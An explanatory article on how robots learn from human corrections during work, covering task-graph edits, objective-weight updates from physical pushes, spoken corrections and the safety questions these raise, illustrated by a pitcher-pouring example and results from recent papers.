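# How robots can learn safely from human corrections while they work

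## What does it mean to correct a robot's task model while it is working?

In imitation learning, a person shows a robot how to do a task, usually by guiding its arm or steering it remotely, and a program fits a model to the recorded examples. This spares people from writing code for every task, but the examples never cover everything the robot will meet. In interactive imitation learning, a person also watches the robot work and steps in when it goes wrong, and the robot learns from the intervention. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) surveys these methods and lists what a teacher can contribute: full demonstrations, small adjustments, grades, and comparisons between attempts.

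A robot that learns from corrections while it works is moving objects near people as its behaviour changes. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide how a correction changes what the robot has learned, and how to keep the robot from doing damage during that process.

### A pitcher with its lid on

Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, in *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to pour from a pitcher into a mug and then return the pitcher to the table. The pitcher's lid was already open in every demonstration used to build the first model. When the lid is closed, the robot has to remove it before pouring, but the first model doesn't include that step. Without a correction, the robot would presumably lift the pitcher, tip it over the mug and pour nothing.

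A demonstration is a complete example of the task recorded by a person. The task model is whatever the robot has learned that determines how it does the task, such as a graph of steps, an objective, a motion or a neural network. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. When the task model is a neural network, it is often also the policy. The pouring robot's task model is instead a graph, in which each step has its own policy and conditions for when the step may begin and end. An episode is one attempt at pouring, from start to reset.

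The supervisor is the person watching the robot, either an expert or an ordinary user. A correction is any input the supervisor gives during execution to indicate that the robot should act differently. It can be a push on the arm, a remark ("take the lid off first"), a partial demonstration, or a takeover, in which the supervisor controls the robot directly for a while and then hands control back. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Short and colleagues, 2018) defines a partial demonstration as one that a person gives at or near the point of failure. In *FlowCorrect* (2026), a method for adapting neural network policies, the supervisor gives only small changes relative to what the robot is already doing, which non-experts often find more natural than demonstrating the exact action.

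A correction to a robot's task model has to change what the robot does the next time. If the supervisor just reaches over and flips the lid open, that helps the robot finish this pour, but it will fail in the same way tomorrow because its task model hasn't changed.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too low on the handle. The pitcher now hangs at a slight angle, and the camera shows a view that no demonstration contained. The policy learned from other views, so its next action is a little worse than usual. That tilts the pitcher further, and the next view is even less like the demonstrations. Errors compound in this way because a robot's actions determine what it senses next. When a program labels photographs, by contrast, a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next.

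Distribution shift is the gap between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters in use. The low grip is a shift caused by the robot's own mistake, while the closed lid is one caused by a change in the world. Good demonstrations help little with either. A competent person seldom grips the handle badly, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from a bad grip, and another hundred clean pours would mostly cover situations the policy already handles. A correction starts from the point where the policy went wrong, which Celemin and colleagues count among the main advantages of interactive teaching. DAgger, a standard algorithm, applies the same idea by collecting an expert's actions at the states the learned policy visits.

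Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared extra demonstrations with corrections on eight tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots, including making microwave popcorn and packing books into a box. Their starting policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised that to 58.3%. Adding 100 episodes with corrections instead raised it to 93.9%. On one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it to 90%.

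Part of the gain might have come from gathering corrections over four rounds and retraining after each. In the two simulated tasks, Ai and colleagues also collected all 100 corrected episodes using the original, unchanged policy. Success still reached 80.0% and 89.2%, far above the 30.4% and 55.6% achieved with demonstrations alone, so most of the benefit in those tasks came from collecting data while the policy ran, not from repeated retraining. Corrections improved the policy more per recorded episode, but it is less clear whether they did so per hour of human attention, because the team measured how long operators held the controls and not how long they spent watching the episodes.

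### The loop, step by step

The robot starts the task using its current model while a supervisor watches and corrects it if, for example, it is about to ignore a closed lid. In the system of Ai and colleagues, the operator holds a pair of motorised miniature arms that follow the policy's commands. Touching a grip gives the operator control of the robot's arms, torso, wheels and grippers all at once. Letting go returns control to the policy, which plans again from the robot's current position. Other systems let the robot ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a paper on teaching robots to use their whole bodies, calls the first approach human-gated and the second robot-gated.

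Next the system records the takeover in more detail than video alone would provide. Ai and colleagues store what the robot sensed, the action it carried out, the action the policy proposed, and a label for who was in control. They also mark the 15 frames before each takeover separately. Supervisors react late, so these frames often contain the mistake, and a program that copied them as good examples would learn it.

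The update then uses the recording to revise the task model. For the pouring graph, this means inserting steps for removing the lid. For a neural network, this usually means training it further on old and new data together.

The revised model needs to be checked before anyone relies on it, because a sound correction can still produce a faulty model. Gutierrez and colleagues tested their update algorithm on 25 datasets of pitcher demonstrations, each combining open-lid examples with corrective ones that showed the lid coming off. The algorithm added new steps every time, as it should have, but only 4 of the 25 resulting graphs were correct. Another 9 would have been correct without one of the demonstrations, and 12 contained loops because the algorithm had confused one step with another. The teaching was sound, but the algorithm tended to treat small variations in a familiar movement as a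 new step.

If the model passes, it returns to service as a new checkpoint, a saved version that can be replaced later, or restored if its replacement performs poorly. The update period is the time from the correction to the acceptance of a model that includes it. The supervisor then watches the revised robot, which may now fail in different ways. In experiments by Ai and colleagues, the average takeover time per episode fell by 72% over four rounds.

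### Three speeds of update

The fastest updates take effect within a motion. If the supervisor pushes the arm away from the edge of the table during a pour and the robot revises its path at once, the rest of that pour follows the new path. Some kinds of model need little computation to update. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control on a Mobile Robot* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) used a policy that computes each action as a weighted average of nearby recorded examples, so updating it only requires adding an example to the collection.

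An update this fast leaves no time for a check. If the robot mistakes an accidental bump for an instruction, it acts on the mistake immediately. A fast update also can't undo a motion already under way. Many current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that the robot may have carried out part of an unsuitable chunk before the operator can see where it leads, and proposes showing the operator the planned motion in a headset before the robot moves.

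Updates between episodes are slower. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains in the background while a two-armed robot works. It produces a new checkpoint after every five successful episodes and switches to it only between episodes, so that a single policy governs each attempt. Whenever control changes hands, the system deletes any queued actions because they belong to a plan that no longer fits. A full session took less than an hour per task, with training run on eight H100 processors.

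In this system, the robot still uses the old model for the rest of the current episode and several after it. A robot corrected at its first closed lid could therefore make the same mistake at the next few lids. The system also starts using each new checkpoint at the next episode boundary without a separate trial, so the first episode under the new policy is in effect its test.

After each batch of 25 episodes, Ai and colleagues retrained the policy from a common starting point and redeployed it. Until the batch ends, the robot repeats the same mistake at every closed lid, and the supervisor has to catch it each time. But batching leaves time for proper testing, and the supervisor gets used to how the policy behaves because it stays the same throughout the batch.

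There is little evidence that quicker schedules produce much better robots. Gu and colleagues compared their system with a version that kept the policy fixed during collection and trained afterwards for the same number of steps. Out of 20 attempts per task, the quicker system completed one or two more on three tasks and tied on the fourth, results they call comparable. In the simulated tasks of Ai and colleagues, four rounds beat a single batch by 3.6 and 10 percentage points. The clearer benefit of a short update period is that the robot improves during the working session. Whether that justifies using a less tested model depends on how serious a mistake would be.

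### Failing at the task and causing harm

A robot's safety is separate from its success at a task. A robot that tips a closed pitcher over a mug fails to pour but harms nobody. If the pitcher is open and holds hot water, a small error in aim burns someone whose hand is beside the mug. The robot may also fill the mug perfectly while its elbow swings through the space where someone is standing. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, treat safety as the absence of harmful consequences, for users and surroundings, from what a system does or fails to do, a definition that does not include success at the task.

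A supervisor may take over to save the task or to prevent harm, and the recorded data often do not show which. The labels in both 2026 systems record who was in control, but not whether a takeover rescued a pour or prevented a burn. Gu and colleagues also discard every episode that did not end in success, including those that someone stopped. This is sensible for learning the task, but it removes near-accidents that ended in a stop from the training data. A robot can therefore get better at pouring without learning much about what worried its supervisor.

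Correcting a robot while it works also complicates certification. Eder and colleagues noted that, under guidance then being prepared for robots working beside people, experts would assess the finished hardware, software, workplace and task before deployment. A robot that learns to remove lids on the factory floor has learned a task that no one assessed. They concluded that at least part of the safety assessment might have to happen while the robot runs.

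### Early work

People were correcting learned policies during use before neural network policies became dominant. *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) used a Segway robot, a wheeled platform whose policy issues speed commands many times a second. No teacher can supply the right number for each command, so advice-operators convert general advice into numerical changes to the actions the robot has just taken. For example, advice to turn more sharply would alter the turning speed over a stretch of the path. In 2012, Argall and colleagues compared this feedback with further demonstrations. Feedback improved the policy more with smaller datasets, and the new data covered different situations, a pattern that Ai and colleagues found again in 2026 with far larger models.

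Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, compared learning from corrections with learning from demonstrations the teacher chose. Their learner drove a simulated car at a fixed speed through slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. When the teacher chose the demonstrations and could not correct past errors, the car still spent 2.7% of its test time in collision after 1,300 demonstrations. When the teacher gave only corrections, the car needed 547 of them and had no collisions in the test. The program attached each correction to the earlier moment when the car made the wrong choice, which the teacher could not do in advance.

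But the car had to make those mistakes first. In a combined method, the car also stopped to ask for help when its confidence was low or the situation was unfamiliar. This method needed 703 demonstrations, and the trained car likewise had no collisions. It crashed 188 times during training, compared with 278 with corrections alone. The experiment had only one teacher, who was also an author of the paper, and the simulator ran at less than half speed so that she could correct the car in time. Pouring hot water can't be slowed down like this, and the number of accidents during training matters there at least as much as the final performance.

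*Task Refinement for Autonomous Robots using Complementary Corrective Human Feedback* (Mericli, Veloso and Akin, 2011) describes a way to correct a robot without changing its original program. Small humanoid Nao robots dribbled a ball past stationary defenders under a hand-written controller, and a teacher took over whenever a robot chose a wrong action. The system stored each correction with the situation that prompted it. When a robot later encountered a similar situation, the stored action replaced the controller's choice; otherwise the controller ran as before. This limits the harm a bad correction can do, but it makes the robot's behavior depend heavily on how the system measures similarity.

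All of these methods changed individual actions, but a closed lid calls for a new step in the right place in the sequence. In *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, Niekum, Chitta and colleagues (2013) used corrections during replay to improve a graph of steps for assembling furniture. By 2018, Gutierrez and colleagues saw slow updates as the obstacle, because existing methods had to reconsider the whole dataset or model after each correction. This limited how quickly a person standing beside the robot could teach it. They proposed changing only the part of the graph that applies where the robot got stuck.

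## How does a correction change the steps of a task?

The pouring robot's graph is a finite-state automaton, a set of steps (nodes) joined by arrows (edges) that show which step may follow which. Each step is a skill, such as gripping the handle or tilting the pitcher. If there is an edge from "lift" to "tilt" but none from "grip" to "tilt", the robot can't tilt the pitcher while it is still on the table.

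In the pouring experiment of Gutierrez and colleagues, each node has a policy, a start condition, a stop condition and a dynamics model. The start condition gives the probability that the node's skill should begin in the current situation, and the stop condition gives the probability that it has finished. The dynamics model predicts how an action will change the situation from one moment to the next. At each time step, the robot compares the current node with the nodes its edges lead to and runs the most likely one.

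A correction can edit this graph in three ways:

- **Change a node.** If the robot grips the pitcher only when the handle points right, a demonstration with the handle on the left can widen the start condition for gripping.
- **Add a node.** A robot that has never removed a lid needs a new skill, with its own policy and conditions.
- **Add an edge.** Suppose the robot can already remove lids, but only after fetching a pitcher from a shelf. A new edge would let it use the same skill on a pitcher that is already on the table.

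### Choosing an edit

A corrective demonstration records movement but doesn't specify which edit to make to the task. Gutierrez and colleagues' algorithm, Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations, tries every combination of three settings and compares the results. The settings are whether existing nodes can change, whether new edges can be added, and how many new nodes are allowed, from zero to a limit K. Excluding the combination that allows no changes, there are 4K + 3 candidates, or 15 when K is 3.

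For each candidate, the program turns the graph into a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen variable (here, the active step) accounts for what the sensors record. It then fits this model to the old and new demonstrations together. Nobody has labelled which moments belong to which step, so the program uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. It uses the current parameters to calculate how probable it is that each step was active at each moment, then adjusts the parameters to fit those probabilities. The candidate determines which parameters the program may adjust. For new nodes, the program makes a rough first estimate from the parts of the recording that the old model fits badly, such as the hand moving to the lid.

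The program then finds the most likely sequence of steps behind each corrective demonstration and merges it into the graph. For example, if the sequence is 2, 7, 4 and step 7 is new, the program adds node 7, an edge from node 2 to node 7, and an edge from node 7 to node 4.

To choose among the candidates, the program uses the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, or how probable the demonstration is under the model, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The graph with the lowest score is chosen. A more complex graph usually fits the demonstration better, which lowers the second term, but its extra parameters raise the first. Gutierrez and colleagues count parameters so that k also grows with the number of edges.

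They tested this choice in a simulation where a gripper sorts coloured blocks into bins. In one test, the robot could sort red blocks only from the left half of the table, and an expert then demonstrated sorting one from the right half. The scores for that demonstration were:

| Graph | AIC |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, left half only | −5,775.34 |
| Existing sorting step widened to the whole table | −10,873.87 |
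| Separate sorting step added for the right half | −8,152.87 |

The scores are negative because the measurements are continuous, so L is a probability density and can be greater than one. The widened step scores better by 2,721 points. A separate step fit the demonstration more closely, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. Each unit of ln L changes the score by two points, so ln L would have had to be about 1,360 units higher still for the two options to tie. Widening also makes sense because sorting from the right is the same skill in a different place.

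Another simulated robot could sort a blue block only if someone put it in the gripper. The program again reused what the robot already had, because adding an edge from its existing grasping step scored −771.55, lower than the −380.01 for a new grasping step. These tests covered only the final choice between graphs, which the team had built beforehand from expert demonstrations.

### Why most of the pouring graphs were wrong

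With a real pitcher, the algorithm had to find the new steps itself, and only 4 of its 25 graphs were correct. This was because of how the team assembled the datasets. They recorded five pours with the lid closed, then cut the lid removal from the start of each recording to get five pours with the lid open. Every dataset combined four of the trimmed recordings with four of the full ones.

In five of the datasets, both groups of four came from the same recordings, so the pouring part of each correction was identical to a pour the robot had already learned from. Four of the five resulting graphs were correct. In the other 20 datasets, one correction included a pour that was new to the model, and none of the resulting graphs was correct.

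A supervisor never repeats a movement exactly, so 0 out of 20 is a better guide to practical use than 4 out of 25. The algorithm tends to mistake small variations for new steps, probably in part because its dynamics model predicts each moment from the one before using a simple linear formula. If a new pour curves slightly more than the old ones, the prediction is a little off at every moment, and these errors add up over the recording. Adding a new node removes them in exchange for a fixed number of extra parameters. The team suggested modelling the whole path of a movement instead.

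In the experiment, the team evaluated the structure of the graphs and didn't count successful pours. The experiment only required adding nodes. Changing nodes and adding edges worked in the simulation, but the team left testing both on a real robot for future work.

### Editing only where the robot got stuck

Gutierrez and colleagues proposed the State-Indexed Task Updates algorithm to speed up corrections. It uses the robot's current situation to narrow the search for an edit.

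Suppose the robot has reached for the pitcher and stopped at a closed lid. The supervisor guides its arm to remove the lid and then to grip the handle. The program divides this partial demonstration into segments and handles them in order. For the lid segment, it looks up which nodes could start in the current situation and checks whether any of their policies match the movement. None does, so it creates a node for removing the lid and adds an edge to it from "reach", the last step the robot ran. For the next segment, it finds the existing gripping node, retrains it with the new example and adds an edge to it from the lid node. If some of the nodes it has looked up do nearly the same thing, it merges them. It leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

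The program therefore runs the computationally heavy comparisons only on the nodes that apply at that moment. In a graph of 60 steps where four could start with the arm in its present position, it compares the movement with four policies instead of refitting all 60. The 2018 paper gives no timings, so the speed advantage is only an argument from the design. The paper proposes a study in which people new to robot teaching would correct tasks such as pouring and scooping, but reports no results.

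The local method also uses less evidence. The robot learns a new node's start condition from a single positive example, the situation in which that segment began. The negative examples come from the other steps that can follow the same node. The robot may therefore have to learn when a lid needs removing from only one example of a closed lid.

In these demonstrations, the teacher marks a few key poses instead of recording a continuous movement, and names the object each pose relates to. A new segment begins when the object changes. This format might help with the confusion that spoiled the pouring graphs. Key poses contain less accidental variation, and earlier research found that novices teach more successfully with them. The method still depends on people dividing up the task consistently.

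### Telling the robot which step comes next

Guiding an arm through a missing step takes effort. If the robot stores its steps as an explicit script, the supervisor can sometimes edit the script directly just by saying what should happen. In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that has learned to pass a knife by moving it forward. When the instructor tells it to move the knife towards the person instead, the program replaces one term in the stored script.

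Spoken corrections are harder to handle once the robot has started moving. If the supervisor says "take the lid off first" while the robot is holding the pitcher over the mug, the robot has to stop and put the pitcher down before it can reach for the lid. Thierauf and colleagues' system works out whether the robot can switch to the corrected action immediately or has to undo something first. The system needs a safe and responsive way to halt the robot.

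By 2024, researchers were also using speech to correct robots whose steps came from a neural network instead of a script. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a high-level policy takes in camera images and outputs a short instruction every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction and the images into movement. The supervisor can say "stop" and give a different instruction, which temporarily replaces the one from the high-level policy. The robot can respond at once because its low-level policy was already trained on many such instructions. Later, the team trains the high-level policy on the supervisor's recorded corrections and leaves the low-level policy unchanged.

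The three test tasks, each requiring two arms, were packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate. Before any corrections, the robot never packed all three items into the bag in 20 attempts. Spoken corrections from people with no background in robotics raised success at the different stages of bag packing by 25 to 50 percentage points. After training on these corrections, the robot improved by 20 to 45 points with nobody speaking to it. For plate cleaning, the gain was 15 to 25 points both with live corrections and after training. The robot therefore kept much of the benefit without a supervisor speaking. The trained policy had begun to issue its own corrections, such as opening the gripper wider before another attempt.

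But a remark can only trigger skills that the low-level policy already has. "Take the lid off" only helps a robot that has practised removing lids. Shi and colleagues found that success was still far from perfect even when a person could override any instruction, and concluded that further progress required better low-level skills. When they replaced the high-level policy with a fixed sequence of instructions, the robot did up to 30% worse than with the uncorrected policy because the sequence couldn't react to mistakes. A hand-written graph with no edges for recovery would have the same weakness.

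### Self-correction in surgery

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair of policies for the part of a gallbladder removal in which the robot clips and cuts the duct and artery attached to the organ. The high-level policy outputs the next task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. To teach recovery, operators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to get out of them. According to the project page, the training also included fine-tuning on language while the system ran.

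The robot completed the procedure on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The organs were outside the body and absent from the training data. No human intervened, so the robot made all the corrections itself, about six per procedure according to ZME Science. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to correct its choice of step, but not how well it responds when a surgeon disagrees. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the system and could stop it and finish by hand.

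Eight successes are also a small sample for judging a surgical system. A system that failed three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 tries. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article on the system, reports that the high-level policy predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the need for a correction with 95% accuracy, but chose the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time. A small movement in the wrong direction may do little harm because the policy reassesses the scene three seconds later, but no later instruction can reverse a cut in the wrong place.

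### What one sentence cannot fix

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a single large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two such policies on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the instructions that the policies failed by type of error. In about half the cases, the policy misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the bowl in the middle of the picture instead of the middle bowl in the row. In nearly a quarter, it picked the wrong object. In another 22% to 23%, it reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. In the remaining 5% to 7%, it finished one part of the task and abandoned the next.

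The CorrectVLA method deals only with misjudged movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a small adjustment to the policy's actions during that window in later attempts. On a real arm whose base researchers had moved, this raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 because the policy never got beyond the first step.

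A closed lid, like the shirt and the boxes, requires a change to the steps. An adjustment can make the robot push harder or reach lower, but it can't add a step that the policy isn't attempting. Kwon and colleagues found that over 70% of failing instructions lacked the right target or plan, so most failures needed something closer to a change in the steps. CorrectVLA also leaves the policy unchanged. It replays the adjustment each time and needs a new sentence for each new task or new shift in the surroundings.

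The simulated results are weaker than those on the real arm. One sentence of correction per task recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare this with retrying without a correction, so some of these attempts might have succeeded anyway. They replayed the adjustment only after failures. When they applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail. The adjustment had no condition limiting when it applied, so it also altered attempts that were going well.

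### Reading an edit before using it

In a graph, edges and start conditions limit where a correction applies. People can also read the edit. Adding lid removal to the pouring graph might create one node and two edges, and a supervisor who knows nothing about hidden Markov models can see whether the new step comes before the pour. A program can trace every route through the graph and confirm, for example, that each route to "tilt" first passes through "move over the mug". Retraining a neural network changes a large set of numbers and gives people no comparable way to inspect the steps.

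But an arrow shows only that one step may follow another. The start condition, which determines when this happens, is a formula over distances, heights and angles that few supervisors could check by eye. In the pouring experiment, the robot's measurements didn't directly record whether the lid was on. The closest measurement was a set of three numbers summarising which way the pitcher's surfaces faced.

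A wrong edge can therefore start a skill at the wrong point in the task. Suppose a faulty update adds an edge from pouring back to lid removal, creating a loop. If the robot then wrongly judges that the start condition for lid removal is met, it may let go of a tilted pitcher to reach for its lid. The rule for choosing the next node makes this more likely because it picks the most probable permitted node, even if all of them are improbable, and has no threshold below which the robot stops and waits. Another correction could narrow the start condition for lid removal, but none of the three edits deletes an edge. To remove the edge, someone would have to edit the graph by hand or restore an earlier checkpoint.

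Writing the conditions as plain rules can make them easier to check. *Asking the Right Questions*, by Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes, describes a program that turns a complaint into a rule for the robot's motion planner. If the user says "The cup was too close", the program asks whether the rule should concern the cup and a distance. It keeps asking until the user confirms a specific rule, such as a minimum distance between the cup and a person. The rule is either true or false in any situation, so it is much easier to inspect than a learned start condition. However, the user can choose only from the kinds of rule that the designers supplied.

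In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model turns corrections into rules. The supervisor takes over, fixes the problem and says what was wrong. The model then writes a short program with a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for the behaviour to avoid, such as tilting a mug while placing it on a plate. The robot's original policy doesn't change. When the condition holds and the penalty is high enough, the system samples several short sequences of actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and runs the one with the lowest penalty. After one correction about hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine, the rule prevented the same collision in all 10 new simulated scenes. In three tasks on a real robot, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best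 method.

The system tests each rule against the recorded corrections before using it. The rule must assign a higher cost to the robot's behaviour before the takeover than to the supervisor's behaviour afterwards, and it must trigger at least once before the takeover. The trigger test is weak because the program sets the threshold at the lowest cost found in the moments before the takeover, so almost any rule will pass if its condition becomes active and its cost varies. If a rule still fails after the permitted number of revisions, the system uses the last version anyway. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a rule captures what the supervisor meant in every situation. The revised model still needs to be tested in new situations before it takes control.

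A more cautious design does not let corrections change the order of the steps. In *SurgeCount* (2026), a two-armed robot counts surgical sponges, following a protocol the operator wrote in advance. A vision-language model selects each step but can choose only from skills the robot has trained on, and the system records each transition for later review. Operators' corrections are used only to retrain individual skills. The robot can still choose the wrong skill, and the record helps only after the mistake.

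## How does a push or a nudge change the robot's motion and aims?

A robot can have every step of a task in the right order and still do one badly. Suppose the pouring robot carries the pitcher to the mug at shoulder height, so the pitcher would smash if it slipped. The supervisor pushes the arm down towards the table rather than editing the graph, because "carry" is already the right step.

Most robots that work in contact with people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when the supervisor pushes it but springs back when they let go, so they would have to hold it down all the way to the mug. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence of what the person wants and uses it to change the rest of the motion.

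### Reading a push as evidence

The task model here is an objective, a formula that scores possible paths so that a planner can pick the best one. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as how low the arm carries the pitcher or how upright the pitcher stays:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a path, each Φ is a feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each θ is a weight. The designer supplies the features, and the robot has to estimate the weights the person has in mind. A push sets off four steps:

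1. **Deform the path.** The program bends the planned path in the direction of the push. It keeps both ends fixed and spreads the bend smoothly over neighbouring points, so a push at one moment yields a complete alternative path.
2. **Compare the features** of the deformed and planned paths.
3. **Shift the weights** by the difference, multiplied by a learning rate α: θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(deformed) − Φ(planned)].
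4. **Replan** with the new weights and follow the new path, still under impedance control.

Here is the update for a single downward push, with invented numbers and α = 0.5:

| | Carrying low | Staying upright |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the push | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Features of the planned path | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Features of the deformed path | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Difference | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Weights after the push | 0.30 | 0.55 |

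Under the old weights, the planned path scores 0.57 and the deformed path 0.55, so the robot preferred to carry the pitcher high. Under the new weights, the planned path scores 0.585 and the deformed path 0.65. The planner then looks for the best path under the new weights, which may carry the pitcher even lower than the deformed path does.

The rule comes from a model of why people push. Losey and colleagues assume that people usually choose corrections that lead to higher-scoring paths without much effort. After several approximations that make the calculation fast enough to run during a motion, the best estimate of the weights is the one that maximises

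Σ[R(deformed) − R(planned)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum covers every push so far and θ₀ is the starting set of weights. The first part favours weights under which the corrected paths beat the planned ones, and the second part penalises moving far from the start. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The size of each step depends only on α and the difference in features, so an accidental bump changes the weights as much as a deliberate push that bends the path in the same way.

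A robot could also keep the deformed path without changing its weights. In a simulation of carrying coffee around a laptop, a robot that learned new weights kept clear of the laptop after four corrections, while deformation alone took more corrections and more effort. Learned weights also apply to the rest of the task, so if someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the new path keeps further from the next one too.

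Losey and colleagues then had ten people correct a real seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. People pushed with less force and for less time when the arm learned from their corrections than when it used impedance control alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". This matters for safety because a person standing beside an arm needs to know where it will go after a push.

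### When one push teaches several things

In the worked example, the supervisor only wanted the pitcher lower, but the push also tilted it slightly, so the weight on staying upright fell from 0.60 to 0.55. After three more pushes with the same effect, the weight on carrying low would be more than twice the weight on staying upright (0.90 against 0.40), and the robot might let the pitcher spill to keep it near the table. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is hard to avoid because few people can move one part of a seven-jointed arm without moving the rest.

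One remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct one feature. The program finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the weight for carrying low still rises to 0.30, but the weight for staying upright remains at 0.60. The next push can change a different weight.

A simulated person kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their body while trying to lower it. They had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two methods did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

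The results with real people were less clear. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high and, in one of two tasks, also held it at the wrong angle. When both were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended up with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less well. One possible reason is that the accidental tilt was sometimes larger than the intended lowering, so the program updated the wrong weight and ignored the right one. In both tasks the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. But they didn't spend less time or use less force correcting it.

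These objectives had only two or three easily understood features. A household robot would need many more, so a single push would disturb more of them at once.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Both update rules assume the designer has thought of everything the person might care about. Suppose the supervisor pushes the pitcher away from a child, but the robot's only features are the pitcher's height and uprightness. The push will probably change the height a little, and the robot will learn something about height that the supervisor didn't mean to teach it.

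Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. The program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight given to effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1 and u has a squared size of 10. If u* has a squared size of 9, the person pushed efficiently and β is 1. If u* has a squared size of 2, β drops to 0.125. In that case, most of the effort had no effect on the robot's features, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

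To interpret β, the team recorded pushes from twelve people, knowing the purpose of each push, and compared β for pushes the features could explain with β for pushes they couldn't. The robot uses this comparison to choose a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies its usual step by that number. With a multiplier of 0.1, the push in the worked example would raise the weight on carrying low from 0.10 to 0.12 instead of 0.30.

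Another twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. It performed about as well as the ordinary update when the robot had the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the one people wanted than the ordinary update did, and people reported less unintended learning. They did not feel that the robot completed the task any better, which makes sense because low confidence stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't give it the missing feature.

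The robot still has to do something after a push it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest it could stop and ask if it is working jointly with someone, or discard the correction and carry on if it is assisting nearby. Carrying on looks like the wrong default for a robot holding hot water. A person may shove the arm because it is about to hit them, and if the robot has no feature for distance to people, it will return to the same path.

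Low confidence is also an imperfect warning. In a related test, people guided the arm through full demonstrations that kept a cup away from their bodies, and some of these kept it away from a laptop too. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, so it concluded with high confidence that people wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. Adding features makes such coincidences more common, because with enough features, some combination will fit almost any single correction. When confidence is low, the method can't tell whether a feature is missing or the push was clumsy.

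### Correcting a motion without losing its goal

Some robots store a motion directly and have no objective to adjust. They can use a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position, like a current that carries the arm to the mug from wherever it starts. The motion is stable if the arm reliably settles at its goal. Refitting the rule after a correction can remove this stability, for example by creating a point short of the mug where the velocity is zero and the arm stops.

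Kronander, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard proposed locally modulated dynamical systems in 2015 to prevent this. If the original rule is ẋ = f(x), where x is the arm's position and ẋ its velocity, the corrected rule is

ẋ = M(x) f(x)

The matrix M(x) changes the direction and speed of the robot's motion. Corrections change M only in a bounded region that surrounds the places where the person made them and excludes the goal. Everywhere else, M leaves the motion unchanged.

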